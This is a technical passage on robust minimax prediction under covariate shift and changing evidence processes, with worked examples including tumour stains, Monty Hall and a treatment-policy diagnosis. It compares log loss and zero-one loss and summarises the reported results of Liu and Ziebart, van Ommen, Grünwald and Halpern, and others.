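The adversary's label probabilities P must match the feature averages on the training inputs, but the loss is measured on the inputs where the predictor is used. Using the same P in both expressions encodes the covariate-shift assumption.

One can solve the game by using Lagrange multipliers to replace the constraint with an extra term in the adversary's payoff. The vector θ contains one multiplier for each feature. If the adversary chooses label y at input x, its payoff is the forecaster's loss plus ρ(x) θ·f(x, y). The density ratio ρ(x) appears because the constraint weights x by its training density, while the loss weights it by its density in use.

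With two labels, only the difference between the bonuses matters. Let s be the score gap, the value of θ·f for label 1 minus its value for label 2, and let d = ρ(x)s. If the forecaster gives label 1 probability q, the adversary earns −ln q + d from label 1 and −ln(1 − q) from label 2. The forecaster wants the larger of the two to be as small as possible, so they should be equal:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = d, or q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

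With more than two labels, q(y | x) is proportional to exp(ρ(x) θ·f(x, y)), which is the softmax formula of ordinary logistic regression with every score multiplied by the density ratio ρ(x). In the two-label case, a score gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 0.95 where the ratio is 1 and 0.57 where it is 0.1. Where there was no training data, the ratio is 0 and each label gets a probability of 0.5.

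Fitting the multipliers θ does not require large weights, because the slope of the expected log loss in use contains a factor ρ(x) that turns the average over inputs in use into an average over training inputs. Training therefore only has to adjust θ until the forecasts reproduce the feature averages on the training slides. The ratio ρ(x) still affects every forecast, so a bad estimate of it can make the forecasts worse.

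Importance weighting is a special case. Suppose the forecaster assumes that the reweighted training averages hold at the second hospital and requires the adversary to match them on the inputs there. The ratio is then used to weight the training cases and is no longer part of the forecast itself. Liu and Ziebart prove that, under this assumption, the method is equivalent to minimising weighted log loss.

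### The same game under zero-one loss

Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, extended the game to other losses. Under zero-one loss, the forecaster names label 1 with probability q. The adversary earns 1 − q + d from label 1 and q from label 2. Setting these equal gives

q = (1 + d)/2.

If d is above 1, label 1 is better for the adversary at every q, so the forecaster does best to name label 1 every time. If d is below −1, the forecaster never names it. The formula is therefore cut off at 0 and 1. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) derives a general solution for both losses and any number of labels, and the formula also follows from that solution.

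| Density ratio | Gap of 3 after scaling | Log-loss forecast | Zero-one chance of naming label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.650 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.507 | 0.515 |

Under zero-one loss, the prediction reaches certainty wherever training data are plentiful enough, while under log loss it approaches certainty as the ratio rises but never reaches it. The two games usually produce different gaps because their fitted multipliers differ, so the table only illustrates the shape of each rule.

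Liu and Ziebart's maps of the predictions for two artificial datasets show the same pattern. Both methods are uncertain in corners with little training data. Where the training and target distributions overlap, the zero-one method is more certain, while the certainty of the log-loss method changes gradually from the best-supported region to the worst.

Multiplying both scores by the same positive ratio does not change which is higher. As Segovia-Martín and colleagues note, someone who wants only the top label therefore doesn't need to know the ratio for a new case. The ratio can still affect that label through the fitted multipliers.

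### Two stains, two losses

The stain example shows why the caution is useful. Suppose the forecaster knows only that 80% of training slides show a tumour, and uses this as the single constraint. If a is the tumour rate among common slides and b the rate among rare ones, the adversary must satisfy 0.95a + 0.05b = 0.8. Rare slides hardly affect the training average, so b can take any value from 0 to 1, even though rare slides make up half of those at the second hospital.

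Under log loss, the constraint holds for θ = 0.780, which gives forecasts of 0.815 for common slides and 0.519 for rare ones. Under zero-one loss, θ is 0.526. The scaled gap is then exactly 1 for common slides, so the forecaster always names "tumour" for them. For rare slides the gap is 0.053, so the forecaster names "tumour" with probability 0.526.

| Prediction | Worst-case loss at the second hospital | Loss there if both rates are 0.8 |
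|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0.8 for every slide (log loss) | 1.026 | 0.500 |
| Robust forecast (log loss) | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Always name "tumour" (zero-one loss) | 0.579 | 0.200 |
| Robust lottery (zero-one loss) | 0.342 | 0.342 |

Both robust predictions are equalizer rules, so their loss is the same in both columns. If the tumour rate doesn't depend on the stain, the robust forecast adds 0.085 nats of log loss, about a fifth of the 0.440 nats it saves in the worst case. Under zero-one loss, the lottery adds 0.142, about three fifths of the 0.237 it saves, which is again a larger fraction than under log loss.

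### Forecasts that are nearly uniform

The robust forecast can be too cautious to be useful. Liu and Ziebart criticise their own earlier method for this, especially when there are many inputs. Suppose a slide has ten independent measurements, each with a value half as common in training as in use. The density ratio for the whole slide is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, which reduces a score gap of 3 to 0.003 and gives a forecast of 0.501. The model therefore treats the slide as unlike anything in the training set, even though each measurement may be unremarkable on its own.

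To remedy this, they split the inputs into groups, which they call feature views, and use a separate ratio for each group they trust to generalise. Suppose the patients' ages have the same distribution at both hospitals, but the stain has a ratio of 0.1. Age contributes 2 to the score gap and stain contributes 1. The original method multiplies both by 0.1, which gives a forecast of 0.57. With age as a trusted view, the gap is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 and the forecast is 0.89.

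This extra confidence depends on estimating how age relates to tumours among patients with the second hospital's mix of stains. The method makes this estimate by weighting the training cases, so some of the instability of importance weighting can return. Someone also has to decide which views to trust. In experiments on standard datasets, Liu and Ziebart treated each input as a view and trusted it if its training and target distributions differed by less than a fixed threshold.

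Assuming that training averages generalise to too wide a region can be as bad as assuming they generalise to too narrow a one. In an artificial example with 100 data points, log loss first improved as the region grew, then got worse when the region covered the whole target distribution, at which point the method is the same as importance weighting.

Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, instead restrict the adversary by using more features. An adversary that has to match only a few averages can do so with confident labels where the target distribution has few inputs, and leave the rest uncertain. In the stain example, matching the tumour rate for each stain separately would determine both a and b, though the rate for rare slides would be estimated from only five cases. In one of their artificial examples, going from simple features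 to products of up to three inputs reduced log loss from 0.74 to 0.53 bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

Kernels let a model use a very large or infinite set of features without computing them one by one. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently rich kernel and accurate density ratios, the method approaches the best possible log loss and error rate as the training set grows. Under these conditions, the excess caution is a small-sample problem. The sample size needed to overcome it depends on the shift, and the theorem gives no convergence rate.

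### Gains in log loss and in accuracy

The 2014 experiments measured only log loss. Liu and Ziebart reduced four standard datasets to two labels each and drew 50 biased training samples from each dataset. The robust method beat a constant forecast of one half on all four. Logistic regression and its importance-weighted version did worse than that forecast on three. On the fourth, a dataset of nursery-school applications, both beat the robust method because the patterns they learned carried over to the target data.

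In 2017, Liu and colleagues reported both measures for six classification problems. Three used standard datasets (Vehicle, Segment and Sat) with artificially biased training samples. In the fourth, Abalone, they trained on infant shellfish and tested on adults. The last two used pairs of handwritten digits, with noise added to the test images. The table compares kernel versions of robust, standard and importance-weighted logistic regression.

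| Dataset | Uniform forecast (bits) | Log loss in bits: robust / standard / weighted | Accuracy in %: robust / standard / weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 / 16.41 / 87.69 | 38 / 37 / 33 |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 / 9.62 / 83.75 | 71 / 70 / 37 |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 / 205.27 / 111.57 | 33 / 30 / 28 |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.58 / 8.52 / 6.91 | 46 / 43 / 42 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 / 0.46 / 0.41 | 88 / 86 / 86 |
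| Digits 7 and 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.44 / 0.49 | 87 / 85 / 86 |

The robust method improved log loss much more than accuracy. Its log loss was many times lower on the first four datasets, while its accuracy was only one to three points higher than standard learning's. It was one to five points more accurate than importance weighting, except on Segment, where it was 34 points more accurate. On Abalone, its log loss was no better than a uniform forecast's, and the linear versions of both robust and standard learning were slightly more accurate.

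The huge log losses come from confident mistakes. Standard learning was wrong on 70% of Sat cases, so its average loss of 205 bits means that it typically gave the true label a probability of around 2⁻²⁹⁰ in those cases. Keeping every probability above 0.001 would have brought the average below 8 bits without changing any top label. Cruder ways of limiting confidence can therefore achieve much of the robust method's gain over the baselines, although 8 bits is still far worse than the robust method's 2.44.

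On Sat, the robust and standard linear models both had an accuracy of 10%, worse than guessing among seven labels. Their log losses differed widely, at 2.57 bits for the robust model and 13.27 bits for the standard one.

Liu and Ziebart tested the zero-one version on four datasets, drawing 30 biased samples from each, with 100 training and 100 test cases per sample. They compared it with a support vector machine (a standard classifier that fits a wide margin between the labels), an importance-weighted version of that machine, and their own zero-one game without any correction for the shift.

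| Dataset | Robust zero-one | Same game, shift ignored | Support vector machine, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 83.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Vertebral | 82.3% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| Vehicle | 54.7% | 53.5% | 49.7% |
| Spam | 75.7% | 71.1% | 72.4% |

The robust method was the most accurate on all four datasets, though the difference on Seed was not statistically significant. The middle column is the fairest comparison because the methods differ only in how they treat the shift, and the gain there is between 1.2 and 4.6 points. Weighting left the support vector machine's accuracy unchanged to three decimal places on every dataset, so the experiment is weak evidence about importance weighting at its best. The paper doesn't report log loss for these models.

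A separate experiment measured log loss for the method with feature views.

| Dataset | Robust with views | Robust without views | Standard | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Vertebral | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Vehicle | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Spam | 0.85 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 0.97 |

Feature views lowered the robust method's log loss on every dataset, though its results with and without views were comparable on Seed. Without views, the robust method did slightly worse than both baselines on Vertebral and much worse than importance weighting on Spam. Spam has only two labels, so assigning each a probability of one half for every email would have given a log loss of at most 1, well below the robust method's 1.80. The worst-case guarantee depends on accurate feature averages and density ratios, and 100 emails with 57 inputs each may not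 have been enough to estimate them accurately.

Liu and Ziebart also trained models on documents in some languages and tested them on others, with one language in common. The robust method's log loss was between 2.4 and 2.5 bits, close to the 2.58 bits of a uniform forecast over six topics. Feature views lowered this to between 1.7 and 2.0 bits, while the two baselines had losses between 6 and 13 bits. On the standard datasets, they report that feature views also improved accuracy, except on Vehicle, where the two robust versions were comparable. Without views, the robust method was about as accurate as the baselines on those datasets, but sometimes less accurate than logistic regression on the documents.

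Khan (2023) found the expected trade-off in a small independent test. The bachelor's thesis, *How effective are minimax methods in mitigating sample selection bias?*, written at Delft, compared the robust method with logistic regression and a support vector machine on artificial two-dimensional data. The robust method did worst of the three without a shift and best after one. But Khan made the shift by moving the training points sideways while keeping their labels. This also changes the probability of a label at a given point, so it was not pure covariate shift.

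### Weighting both samples

Importance weighting has problems where the density ratio is very small. The robust method can also fail where the ratio is very large, since a ratio of 20 turns a modest score gap of 0.2 into a forecast of 0.98. Segovia-Martín and colleagues divide the correction between the two methods by capping the training weights at a constant C and multiplying the scores by the smaller of Cρ(x) and 1.

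In the stain example, a cap of 5 has the following effect on rare slides.

| Method | Weight of a rare slide in training | Multiplier on its score gap in use | Forecast from a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 10 | 1 | 0.953 |
| Double-weighting, C = 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.818 |
| Robust bias-aware | 1 | 0.1 | 0.574 |

Halving the largest weight shrinks the bound on the estimation error as much as quadrupling the number of training slides, but it also makes forecasts for rare slides less confident. Segovia-Martín and colleagues compute the worst-case loss for several caps and choose the cap with the lowest loss, which requires no labels from the second hospital. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out training cases, would be misleading because those cases follow the wrong distribution.

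The experiments compared double-weighting with five other methods in 21 tests. Sixteen tests used four standard datasets with an artificial shift, and the other five used newsgroup posts, with training data from one period and test data from another. Double-weighting had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, in 17 tests. On the newsgroup posts, its error rates were between 11% and 22%, compared with 34% to 41% for the next best method. The original robust method showed no advantage over importance weighting on these posts, with error rates of 40% to 42% compared with 37% to 43%.

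Segovia-Martín and colleagues trained every double-weighted model once with each loss, and the two error rates never differed by more than one percentage point. They didn't report log loss, where larger differences would probably appear.

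## Shifts in how the evidence is produced

Under covariate shift, patients with the same inputs have the same chance of disease at both hospitals. This assumption fails when a difference in hospital practice changes what an entry in the record means. Suppose doctors at one hospital give a drug mainly to patients with a certain disease, while doctors at another give it to almost everyone. The disease may be equally common at both, but taking the drug is strong evidence of it at the first hospital and weak evidence at the second. In this kind of shift, the frequency of each label stays the same while the probability of the evidence given the label changes.

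### Monty Hall with an unknown host

The Monty Hall problem is a small example of evidence produced by an unknown process. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the other two hide goats. A player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat, and the player may switch to the other closed door.

If the car is behind door 2 or door 3, the host has only one door he can open. If it is behind door 1, he can open either, and the puzzle usually doesn't specify how he chooses. Let h be the probability that he then opens door 3. Once he has opened door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is

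(h/3) / (h/3 + 1/3) = h/(1 + h),

which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The familiar answer of 1/3 assumes that h is 1/2.

In their version, van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, let an adversary choose the host's rule. The robust forecast under log loss is again 1/3 for the player's door and 2/3 for the other closed door, but it no longer depends on an assumption about h. Its loss is ln 3 if the car is behind the player's door and ln 1.5 if it is not, so the expected loss is

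1/3 × 1.099 + 2/3 × 0.405 = 0.637 nats

for every h. No other forecast can guarantee less, because 1/3 and 2/3 are the true probabilities when h is 1/2.

A player who gives each closed door a probability of one half has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. If a player is convinced that the host opens door 3 whenever he can, that player will be certain that the car is behind door 3 when the host opens door 2. The expected loss is then 0.462 nats if the player is right about the host, but infinite if the host sometimes opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1.

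Under zero-one loss, the robust choice is to switch every time. Switching loses only when the first pick was right, so its error is 1/3 for every h. Randomizing between switching and staying can't lower the error, because the car is never more likely to be behind door 1 than behind the other closed door. Knowing the host's rule wouldn't lower it either, although it would reduce the expected log loss by up to 0.174 nats.

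### When different losses share a worst case

The host's action is equivalent to a message that the car is behind one of two doors. The naive update keeps those two outcomes and rescales their probabilities to one half each. This is correct if, for each message, the host is equally likely to send it whichever of its outcomes is true, a condition called coarsening at random. The condition can't hold here. The host always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and door 2 when it is behind door 3, so when it is behind door 1 he would always have to open both, but he opens only one.

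The robust solution under log loss satisfies the reverse of this condition, which van Ommen and colleagues call reverse coarsening at random (RCAR). Under RCAR, the probability of an outcome x given the message is the same number, q(x), for every message in use that includes x. In Monty Hall, door 1 has probability 1/3 whichever door the host opens.

Log loss depends only on the probability of the true outcome. If the forecaster reports these numbers, outcome x therefore has loss −ln q(x) whichever message the host sends, and the expected loss is

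−Σ p(x) ln q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of x before any message. The host's rule doesn't appear in this expression. Some messages may go unused under the worst rule, and for those the values of q must add up to at most 1. The forecaster can then give each outcome in the message at least its q(x), so the host gains nothing by sending it.

In another example, someone rolls a fair die and truthfully reports that the number is in either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. After the first report, the robust forecast is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a roll of 3 or 4 could have led to either report, while 1 and 2 always lead to the first. The expected loss is 1.330 nats, compared with 1.386 for a forecast of 1/4 each.

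The condition also characterises the worst host rule for many other losses if the messages have a suitable structure. In one such structure, every message contains at most two outcomes. Another, based on matroids, covers any game in which each message rules out exactly one outcome. The Monty Hall game has both structures. In these games, a host rule that satisfies RCAR is worst for every loss that treats the outcomes symmetrically and has a finite, continuous entropy. These losses include log loss, the Brier score and randomised zero-one loss.

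Outside these structures, log loss and the Brier score can lead to different answers. The result applies after removing messages contained in others and splitting the game into unconnected parts. Van Ommen and colleagues split one Monty Hall door into two doors with probability 1/6 each. The host opens either both of these or the other door the player didn't pick. Under log loss, the player's door still gets 1/3 after either message. Under the Brier score, it gets about 0.38 when one other door remains closed and 0.28 when two do. The Brier score also depends on how a forecast divides the remaining probability among the wrong outcomes, so the number of wrong outcomes matters.

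Two losses can have the same worst host rule but require different predictions. In Monty Hall, the worst rule under log loss and the Brier score gives the contestant's original door probability 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3, and the forecaster reports those probabilities. Under randomised zero-one loss, a forecaster with the same beliefs switches every time. Zero-one loss can also have several worst rules. In Monty Hall, every host rule is equally bad under zero-one loss, while log loss has a unique worst rule, in which the host chooses fairly between the doors when he can open either.

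For zero-one loss, the worst-case error also depends on whether the player may randomize. Suppose the player makes no initial pick, and the host can open either door with a goat. Choosing between the two closed doors by a fair coin flip has an error of 1/2. A fixed rule might instead name door 1 whenever it is closed and door 2 otherwise. The host can make this rule fail by opening door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and door 2 when the car is behind door 3. The rule's worst-case error is therefore 2/3, and no fixed rule does better.

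With four doors in a ring and a host who leaves two neighbouring doors closed, choosing by lottery does not lower the player's error. Exactly one of doors 1 and 3 is always closed, and a player who names it has an error of 1/2, the same as a player who tosses a coin. Finding the best fixed rule for an arbitrary set of messages is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large problems.

Van Ommen and colleagues prove that the constants the odds add to the loss in Kelly gambling don't change either player's best strategy, so the log-loss solution is robust at any odds. In the Monty Hall problem, after the host opens a door, the gambler should put 1/3 of their money on the door they first chose and 2/3 on the other closed door, however unequal the payouts.

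### A treatment policy that changes

A medical record can also contain evidence from a process that varies between hospitals. *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting* (van Ommen, 2019) uses the motivating example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer, and doctors may prescribe them aspirin because of their risk of heart disease. Aspirin relieves chest pain. A second hospital may prescribe aspirin differently, although the frequency of lung cancer and the effects of cancer and aspirin on pain stay the same.

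His numerical example has three binary variables: the disease X, the treatment Y and the symptom Z. The numbers are easiest to read as describing two diseases, each with its own treatment. Half the patients have disease 0 and half have disease 1, and each patient receives treatment 0 or 1 before anyone knows which disease they have. The symptom disappears (Z = 0) half the time if the treatment matches the disease, and always persists (Z = 1) if it doesn't. The forecaster predicts the disease from the treatment and the symptom, so X is the label and Y and Z are the inputs.

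Two unknown numbers describe the second hospital's policy: α₀, the share of disease-0 patients who receive treatment 0, and α₁, the share of disease-1 patients who receive treatment 1. Each can take any value from 0 to 1, so the uncertainty set contains every distribution of the following form.

| Treatment and symptom | Disease 0 | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 0, Z = 0 | α₀/4 | 0 |
| Y = 0, Z = 1 | α₀/4 | (1 − α₁)/2 |
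| Y = 1, Z = 0 | 0 | α₁/4 |
| Y = 1, Z = 1 | (1 − α₀)/2 | α₁/4 |

If the symptom disappears, the treatment must have matched the disease, so the disease is known with certainty under any policy. If the symptom persists, either disease is possible, and their probabilities depend on the policy.

Some earlier methods look for a set of inputs whose relationship to the label stays the same at both hospitals. Here only the empty set qualifies. As van Ommen pointed out in a talk on the paper, using it would mean making the same decision for every patient. The forecast would then be 0.5, with a log loss of 0.693 nats.

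He instead treats the policy as an adversary's choice. His theorem proves that a worst policy exists whenever the loss has a finite, continuous entropy, and it provides a test for recognising one. A policy is worst exactly when there are two numbers, λ₀ and λ₁, that meet the following condition. Take any treatment and any mix of diseases among the patients who receive it, with a share p having disease 1. The smallest expected loss for these patients, once the symptom is known, must be at most

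(1 − p)λ₀ + pλ₁,

and it must equal this amount for the mix that the worst policy produces under each treatment it uses.

In this example, under log loss or the Brier score, λ₀ and λ₁ are the expected losses for patients with each disease. The test then requires patients with the same disease to have the same expected loss under either treatment. Otherwise the adversary could gain by moving some of them to the treatment with the higher loss.

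Let q be the probability that the forecast gives to the disease that doesn't match the treatment when the symptom persists. A patient with a mismatched treatment has loss −ln q. A patient with a matching treatment has no loss in the half of cases where the symptom disappears, and −ln(1 − q) in the other half. Setting the expected losses equal gives

−ln q = −½ ln(1 − q), or q² = 1 − q,

so q = (√5 − 1)/2 = 0.618. If Y = 0 and Z = 1, for example, the robust forecast gives disease 1 a probability of 0.618. The expected loss is −ln 0.618 = 0.481 nats under every policy.

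The worst policy has α₀ = α₁ = 0.553. Setting both to 2/3 would make the diseases equally likely whenever the symptom persists, but more patients would receive the matching treatment and lose the symptom, which reveals the disease. A forecaster who knew that policy would therefore have a lower expected loss, 0.462 nats.

Under the Brier score, the worst policy has α₀ = α₁ = 0.586, and the robust forecast is also 0.586 instead of 0.618. That forecast has a worst-case log loss of 0.535 nats. Van Ommen therefore advises choosing the loss before solving the problem, even when both candidate losses are strictly proper.

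### Naming a disease

Van Ommen solves the example only for log loss and the Brier score, but similar reasoning gives the answer for zero-one loss. When the symptom disappears, the forecaster names the disease that matches the treatment. When it persists, suppose they name the mismatched disease with probability s. The error probability is then 1 − s for a patient with a mismatched treatment and s/2 for one with a matching treatment. These are equal when s = 2/3, so the error probability is 1/3 under every policy.

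No rule can guarantee a lower error rate. If α₀ and α₁ are both 2/3, the symptom persists in two thirds of patients, who are split evenly between the two diseases. Every rule is then wrong for at least a third of all patients. Van Ommen considers this same policy as a candidate for the worst under log loss and rejects it.

A forecaster who can't use a lottery does much worse. For patients whose symptom persists, there are four deterministic rules:

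- Naming the mismatched disease has an error of 1/2 if every patient receives the matching treatment.
- Naming the matching disease has an error of 1 if no patient receives the matching treatment.
- Naming disease 0 has an error of 1/2 if every patient with disease 1 receives treatment 0.
- Naming disease 1 has an error of 1/2 if every patient with disease 0 receives treatment 1.

When the symptom disappears, naming any disease other than the matching one would only add errors. Every deterministic rule therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1/2, which is no better than naming the same disease for everyone. A forecaster who randomizes can use the evidence to guarantee a worst-case error below 1/2.

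Choosing a disease from the log-loss forecast gives a higher worst-case error than the zero-one solution. Naming the forecast's most probable disease, which is always the mismatched one when the symptom persists, has a worst-case error of 1/2. Drawing the disease at random from the forecast's probabilities lowers this to 0.382, close to the best possible 1/3. Conversely, reporting the zero-one solution's 2/3 as a probability has a worst-case log loss of 0.549 nats, compared with 0.481 for the log-loss forecast.

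### Compared with a standard learner

Suppose a standard learner has unlimited data from a hospital where 90% of patients with each disease receive the matching treatment. Among patients whose symptom persists, a fraction 0.05/(0.05 + 0.225) = 0.182 have the disease that their treatment does not match. The learner assigns this probability to that disease or, if it must choose one disease, predicts the matching one for every patient.

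| Prediction | Loss if the policy stays the same | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard forecast (log loss) | 0.261 | 1.705 |
| Robust forecast (log loss) | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Forecast of 0.5 for everyone (log loss) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Standard label (zero-one loss) | 0.10 | 1 |
| Robust lottery (zero-one loss) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Same disease for everyone (zero-one loss) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The standard learner does worst if no patient at the new hospital receives the matching treatment. Under log loss, the robust forecast's loss is 0.220 nats higher than the standard learner's if the policy stays the same and 1.224 nats lower in that worst case. Under zero-one loss, the lottery's error is 0.233 higher if the policy stays the same and 0.667 lower in the worst case. Both trade-offs are better than most of those in the simple tumour examples, because the effect of treatment on the symptom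 is reliable evidence even when the policy is not.

The robust forecast has a lower expected log loss than the standard one if the share of matching treatments falls below about 76%. The lottery has a lower expected error than the standard label if that share falls below two thirds, though a forecaster who knew the new share wouldn't need a lottery. At a share of one half, for example, naming the mismatched disease whenever the symptom persists has an error of only 0.25.

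In the earlier examples, robust log-loss forecasts moved from the training probability towards one half. Here the forecast moves from 0.182 past one half to 0.618, which changes the most probable disease. The standard learner relies on most treatments at the first hospital having matched the disease. Without that assumption, a persistent symptom is evidence of a mismatch. A robust forecast can therefore be less uniform than the word "cautious" might suggest.

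The robust forecast can also be badly calibrated. If the new hospital keeps the old policy, the forecast gives the mismatched disease a probability of 62% in a group of patients where only 18% have it. A doctor who read 62% as an ordinary frequency would be seriously misled, even though the guarantee on expected loss still holds.

Narrowing the set of policies doesn't always change the prediction. If the hospital is sure only that at least half of patients with each disease receive the matching treatment, both robust solutions stay the same, because the worst policies are still possible. Under log loss, raising the minimum to 70% lowers the forecast for the mismatched disease to 0.46 and improves the guarantee to 0.449 nats. The expected loss is 0.356 nats if the policy hasn't changed. Under zero-one loss, the forecaster can then name the matching disease with an error of at most 0.3.

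### When to ignore the evidence

Sometimes the robust choice is to make the same prediction for everyone. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which a doctor knows how common flu and tuberculosis are among patients like the current one, and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know which parts or by how much.

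If every relationship between address and disease is possible, ignoring the address minimises the worst-case expected loss. The overall disease rates are fixed, so a prediction that ignores the address has the same expected loss under every relationship. Address and disease may be independent, in which case using the address cannot reduce the expected loss. The argument applies to both log loss and zero-one loss because each depends only on the disease and the prediction.

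Suppose 10% of these patients have tuberculosis. If the doctor ignores the address, forecasting 10% gives an expected log loss of 0.325 nats, and always naming flu gives an error rate of 10%. If the doctor instead updates every distribution in the set on the address, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever neighbourhood the patient comes from. To minimise the worst-case loss, the doctor must then forecast 0.5 under log loss, with an expected loss of 0.693 nats, or toss a fair coin under zero-one loss, with an error rate of 50%. This widening of the range after new evidence is called dilation, and the doctor knows before learning the address that it will happen.

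Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace the conflict to when the adversary chooses a distribution. If the adversary must choose before the evidence appears, the doctor should follow the best plan made in advance. If the adversary can choose afterwards, it can pick a different distribution for each address, so the doctor should solve the problem afresh. The two approaches agree if the set already contains every combination of a possible distribution of addresses with a possible disease rate for each address, a property economists call rectangularity. A hospital normally sets its treatment policy before a patient arrives, so the plan made in advance seems the better model for a policy change.

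Their 2011 paper also gives a general condition under which ignoring evidence is optimal. For every possible set of label frequencies, the uncertainty set must contain a distribution with those frequencies in which the evidence is independent of the label. The diagnostic model does not meet this condition when the forecaster sees both the treatment and the symptom, because no policy can make the pair independent of the disease. Whenever the symptom disappears, the pair identifies the disease. If the symptom never disappears, every treatment must be mismatched, so the treatment still depends on the disease.

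But the condition holds for each input separately. A forecaster who sees only the treatment has to allow for the hospital assigning treatments at random, independently of the disease. One who sees only the symptom has to allow for the share of matching treatments being the same for both diseases, which would make the symptom equally common in both. Either input alone therefore leaves the guarantees at 0.693 nats and an error of 1/2, while the two together improve them to 0.481 nats and 1/3. A method that tests inputs one at a time and discards those that don't help would discard both.

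In the worst case here, solving the problem afresh is no better than ignoring the evidence. If the symptom persists, the probability of either disease could be anything from 0 to 1, so the forecaster reports 0.5 or tosses a coin. If every treatment is mismatched, the expected loss is again 0.693 nats or an error of 1/2. Under the old policy, the losses are lower than those from ignoring the evidence, at 0.381 nats and an error of 0.275, because the forecaster still recognises the disease when the symptom disappears.

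Grünwald and Halpern use Monty Hall to show that the best plan made in advance can differ from both ignoring the evidence and solving the problem afresh after seeing it. Their calculation adds a small penalty ε when the player switches and loses. The best plan in advance is still to switch every time. A player who ignores the opened door stays with door 1, and one who solves the problem afresh switches with probability 1/(2 + ε), slightly less than half the time.

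Many Bayesians would object to ignoring any evidence, since a standard result by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never raises expected loss for forecasters who calculate it from their own prior. Grünwald and Halpern accept this for people whose prior represents their beliefs, but doubt that it justifies the convenient "uninformative" priors that statisticians often use. When there are few data, predictions based on those priors can be worse than predictions that ignore the evidence.

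In one example, a forecaster with a uniform prior on the unknown relationship between the evidence and the disease ignores the evidence at first. After a single earlier case with both the evidence and the disease, the probability for a new patient with the same evidence becomes 4p/(p + 3), where p is the overall disease rate. If p is 10%, one earlier tuberculosis patient from the same neighbourhood raises the forecast to 12.9%, even if the neighbourhood makes no difference. As cases accumulate, the Bayesian forecast approaches the true probabilities, and the forecaster no longer has a reason to ignore the neighbourhood.

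Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that worst-case loss may not be the right standard, and note that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argues against it. A doctor with good reason to think that tuberculosis is more common in one neighbourhood should probably use that information, even without knowing the exact rate.

### Learning about the new process

The diagnostic model relies on knowing which parts of the process can change. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) studies more general problems in which a causal diagram specifies which mechanisms may differ between places. When the diagram and the old data don't determine a classifier's expected loss at the new place, the paper's method computes an upper bound on it. The paper also proposes Causal Robust Optimization, which searches for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss.

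One example shows why evidence produced by the label can still be useful. A classifier that uses an unstable variable W errs 1% of the time at one training site and 4% at another, but 49% at the new site. A classifier that uses only the direct causes of the label errs 20% of the time at all three. The best choice reports a variable Z, which copies the label 90% of the time and W the rest of the time. Its error rates at the three sites are 3%, 5% and 4%. Even if W became completely misleading, the error rate couldn't exceed 10%, because Z copies W in only a tenth of cases.

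Data from the new place can reduce the need for caution. According to *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), each mechanism that doesn't carry over and must be relearned adds an error term proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of cases from the new place.

In van Ommen's example, the forecaster doesn't need diagnoses for those cases. The share of patients who received treatment 0 and lost the symptom is α₀/4, and the share for treatment 1 is α₁/4. A hospital can count both from its records. If 90 of 400 patients are in each group, the estimate of α₀ and α₁ is 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.08. With enough records, the forecaster could identify the policy almost exactly and, if it had not changed, return to the standard forecast, which has an expected loss of 0.261 nats. The robust forecast is therefore most useful before those records exist, or when the policy changes too quickly to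 estimate.

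## Losses between logarithmic and zero-one

Log loss and zero-one loss are the two ends of a continuous family. If q is the probability given to the true label, the loss is

β(1 − q^(1/β)),

where β is at least 1. Setting β = 1 gives 1 − q, the randomised zero-one loss, and as β grows the formula approaches −ln q. Bondugula and colleagues use this form in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*. Other researchers call the same losses alpha-losses, with α = β/(β − 1).

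| Probability given to the true label | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 3.69 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | infinite |

The loss never exceeds β, so a single disastrous forecast can't make the average over a test set infinite.

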